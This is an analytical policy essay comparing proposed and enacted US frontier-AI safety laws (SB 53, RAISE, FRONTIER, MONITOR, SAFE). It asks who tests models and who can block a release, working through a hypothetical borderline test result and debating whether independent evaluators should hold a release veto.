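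Two proposals from the following weeks go much further. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would forbid the release of an advanced model without approval, and it relies on independent verification organizations. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, from September, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard.

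The SAFE AI Act instead has the government do the testing. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline on November 19. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A discussion draft followed within about two weeks.

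As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies, models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a company to limit how quickly its models' capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the rest would take 18 months.

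This comes closest to what Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups had asked for in a September 16 letter to the Senate. They wanted the government, not companies, to set binding safety standards, and they wanted independent audits to be mandatory.

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developer | Nobody but the developer |
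| RAISE (New York) | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Developer | Nobody but the developer |
| FRONTIER, July version | Introduced July 23; sent to two House committees | Developer; verifiers assess the largest companies | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Published by Politico October 16; never introduced | Self-certified evaluators | Federal court, if Commerce petitions |
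| FRONTIER, revised | Public by early December | Verifiers | The government |
| MONITOR | Introduced December 3 | Verifiers | Regulator, by withholding approval |
| SAFE | Outline November 19, then a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Secretary of Commerce |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

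Supporters of private verifiers expect the market to keep the verifiers honest. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, wants competing verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", in a statement that Capitol Releases published. The July FRONTIER text provides only some of this accountability. A verifier could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only over deaths or serious injuries caused by willful misconduct. Some protection from lawsuits is probably necessary, since few firms would become verifiers if a single judgment could bankrupt them. But it means that accountability depends almost entirely on the threat of losing the license, and the official who can revoke it answers to the Secretary.

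### A borderline result under four regimes

Suppose a developer has promised not to release a model without extra safeguards if it succeeds in at least 30% of attempts at a hacking test. The model succeeds in 44 of 200 attempts (22%) when the developer's team runs the test, and in 68 of 200 (34%) when an outside evaluator runs it.

If both teams had used the model equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evaluator has probably found a better way to elicit the ability, so its score should count for more. That score isn't conclusive, though, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would reach 34% or more in about one in eight sets of 200 attempts, and a slightly weaker model could too. Anyone who had to prove beyond serious doubt that the model was over the threshold, or that it was under, would fail.

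| Regime | Who learns of the disagreement | Who settles it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer and the evaluator, unless one of them publishes it | The developer | Whenever it likes |
| Anthropic's draft | The developer, the evaluator and, if it investigates, Commerce | A federal judge, if Commerce petitions | When the judge rules |
| FRONTIER, July version | Commerce, on the same day as the developer; the public within 30 days, subject to redactions | The developer, unless the Secretary issues an order | The written exchange ends by day 30; a provisional order lapses by day 45 |
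| MONITOR | The regulator that has to approve the model | The regulator | Before release |

In California, the developer could report its 22% and release the model. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so leaving out the 34% might be illegal if the developer knew about it. But the state would have to find out about the omission, and the law doesn't require the developer to use an outside evaluator.

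Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce might well decide not to go to court, because its evidence would be a score only slightly above the threshold and the developer's lawyers would cite the 22%. The judge would then have to decide which team was better at prompting a model.

Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer couldn't hide the disagreement, because the verifier's report would go directly to Commerce. But the developer could release the model the day the report arrived. A score of 34% on one test is unlikely to count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Secretary would have little basis for an order. The developer might also argue that it had followed its own framework, since the framework may not specify whose measurement counts.

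Under MONITOR, the regulator would have to deal with the problem, because the model couldn't be on sale in the meantime. Under SAFE, both the 34% result and the standard would be the government's own, so the developer would be disputing them with the department that decides on release.

All four regimes would work better with two rules agreed before testing. First, the higher score should count unless the developer can show a flaw in the method behind it. Second, a close result should lead to more runs before any legal argument. If the teams repeated the evaluator's method another 800 times and the rate stayed at 34%, the margin of error would shrink from about 6.6 percentage points to about 3, putting the model clearly over the threshold. With enough computing power, the extra runs might take only a few days.

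### Should the evaluator have a veto?

The simplest way to make an evaluator's findings count is to let the evaluator forbid the release. The evaluator has examined the evidence most closely, and a developer couldn't get around its veto by waiting for the controversy to fade or finding a more sympathetic official. The Army bought the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle in quantity after every tester had found it unsuitable. The Army can improve a truck's manuals after buying it, but a model that helps someone release a pathogen may do harm before anyone can fix it.

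Another argument for a veto is that it makes the evaluator commit to a judgment. An evaluator that knows an official will make the decision can write a vague report and leave the official to take the blame.

But a veto would also damage the evaluator's judgment. If a score of 34% automatically costs a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, the developer will challenge every test, and an evaluator unsure of its result may prefer to report 29%. An evaluator without a veto can report an ambiguous warning sign without stopping the release, so it can be frank much earlier.

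The decision also depends on factors that capability tests don't measure. The same 34% result might be acceptable in a model that goes to 20 vetted security firms under close monitoring, but not in one that anyone can download and alter. Defenders may also need the model to find weaknesses before criminals do. A small testing organization is no better placed to weigh these factors than an elected government or an official who answers to one. It would be especially odd to let a private firm ban a competitor's customer from selling a product, and a US court might not allow it.

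The arguments against a veto seem stronger, but they don't justify limiting the evaluator to a right to be heard. A score above the threshold could keep the model at its current stage unless a named official outside the company decided otherwise. The official would have, say, 15 working days to release the model, restrict it or keep holding it. The official could overrule the evaluator but would have to explain why in writing, and both the finding and the explanation would go to Congress. If the official missed the deadline, the hold would continue and the developer could ask a court to order the official to decide.

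This resembles the position of the test director, who cannot veto full production but can stop a test from starting. It goes further, because weapons officials already had to ask for production money, whereas an AI developer needs nobody's money or permission to launch. In the borderline case, the evaluator could report 34% with all its doubts, and those doubts alone would not clear the model.

### Misuse, caution and rivals

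The danger in giving this decision to an official is that the official could use it to punish a company. That is plausible after a summer in which the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline without a formal test. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic's draft shows that the company is more worried about the government acting against it than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone.

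The July FRONTIER text has some good protections against this. The Secretary must give reasons, tell Congress within three days of issuing an order, publish final orders and lift an order once the danger has passed. But the Secretary can issue a provisional order without notice, and courts can review it before a final order only on constitutional grounds. The Secretary also runs the hearing on his own order, though he may appoint an officer to conduct it. A 45-day halt would last half to three-quarters as long as the time between Anthropic's recent releases, so a Secretary could do a lot of harm before any judge looked at the case. Letting a judge review provisional orders within a week would fix much of this with little loss of safety, as long as the model stayed suspended in the meantime.

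The bill also requires federal officials, including the President, to use this procedure if they restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. They could avoid this limit by citing another reason, such as keeping American technology from foreigners, which is roughly what export controls are for.

Favoritism would be harder to spot than punishment, because the Secretary has to tell Congress about orders but not about referrals he ignored. Requiring him to answer every referral in writing would close that gap. It also helps that the evaluator judges the model and the Secretary decides what to do, because others can compare the finding with the decision. If an evaluator finds a model far below the threshold and the Secretary halts it anyway, or finds it far above and he does nothing, Congress and the press can question the mismatch. If the evaluator had a veto instead, a politician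 who wanted the same result would try to influence the test itself, which outsiders would find much harder to see.

Excess caution is a more ordinary problem, since officials get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. The July FRONTIER text gives verifiers a similar reason to be careful. If a model it approved proves dangerous, a verifier can keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which encourages it to recommend fixes for everything. But the developer chooses the verifier, so the verifier also has a reason to recommend as few fixes as possible. These pressures won't necessarily cancel out, and which is stronger may depend on how badly the verifier needs the next contract.

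Deadlines and written reasons make caution easier to challenge, and limited releases reduce the benefits lost to it. An official who isn't sure about a model can let a few monitored customers use it for a month and see what happens. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, so caution makes more sense in that case.

Developers often argue that holding back one model achieves nothing if a rival releases another just as dangerous. Among companies under the same law, this is mainly an argument for applying the release requirement to all of them at once, since each can then wait without falling behind the others. The argument is stronger when the rival is abroad, because a US regulator can bar a foreign company from selling a model to Americans but can't stop someone elsewhere from downloading and misusing it.

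Still, a rival's release is weak evidence that another one would be harmless. The second model might be easier to use, cheaper or better at a particular step, and the evaluator can test this by measuring how much it adds to what the rival's model already provides. The July FRONTIER text exempts information that people can find in similar form elsewhere, but only if the source isn't a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI the bill regulates, so a developer couldn't claim the exemption by pointing to a competitor's unsafe chatbot. The bill's definition of weapons risk is looser. It covers only assistance that "is not publicly available", and a developer might argue that a rival's model had made the assistance public. Congress could settle this with one sentence, preferably before a company makes that argument.
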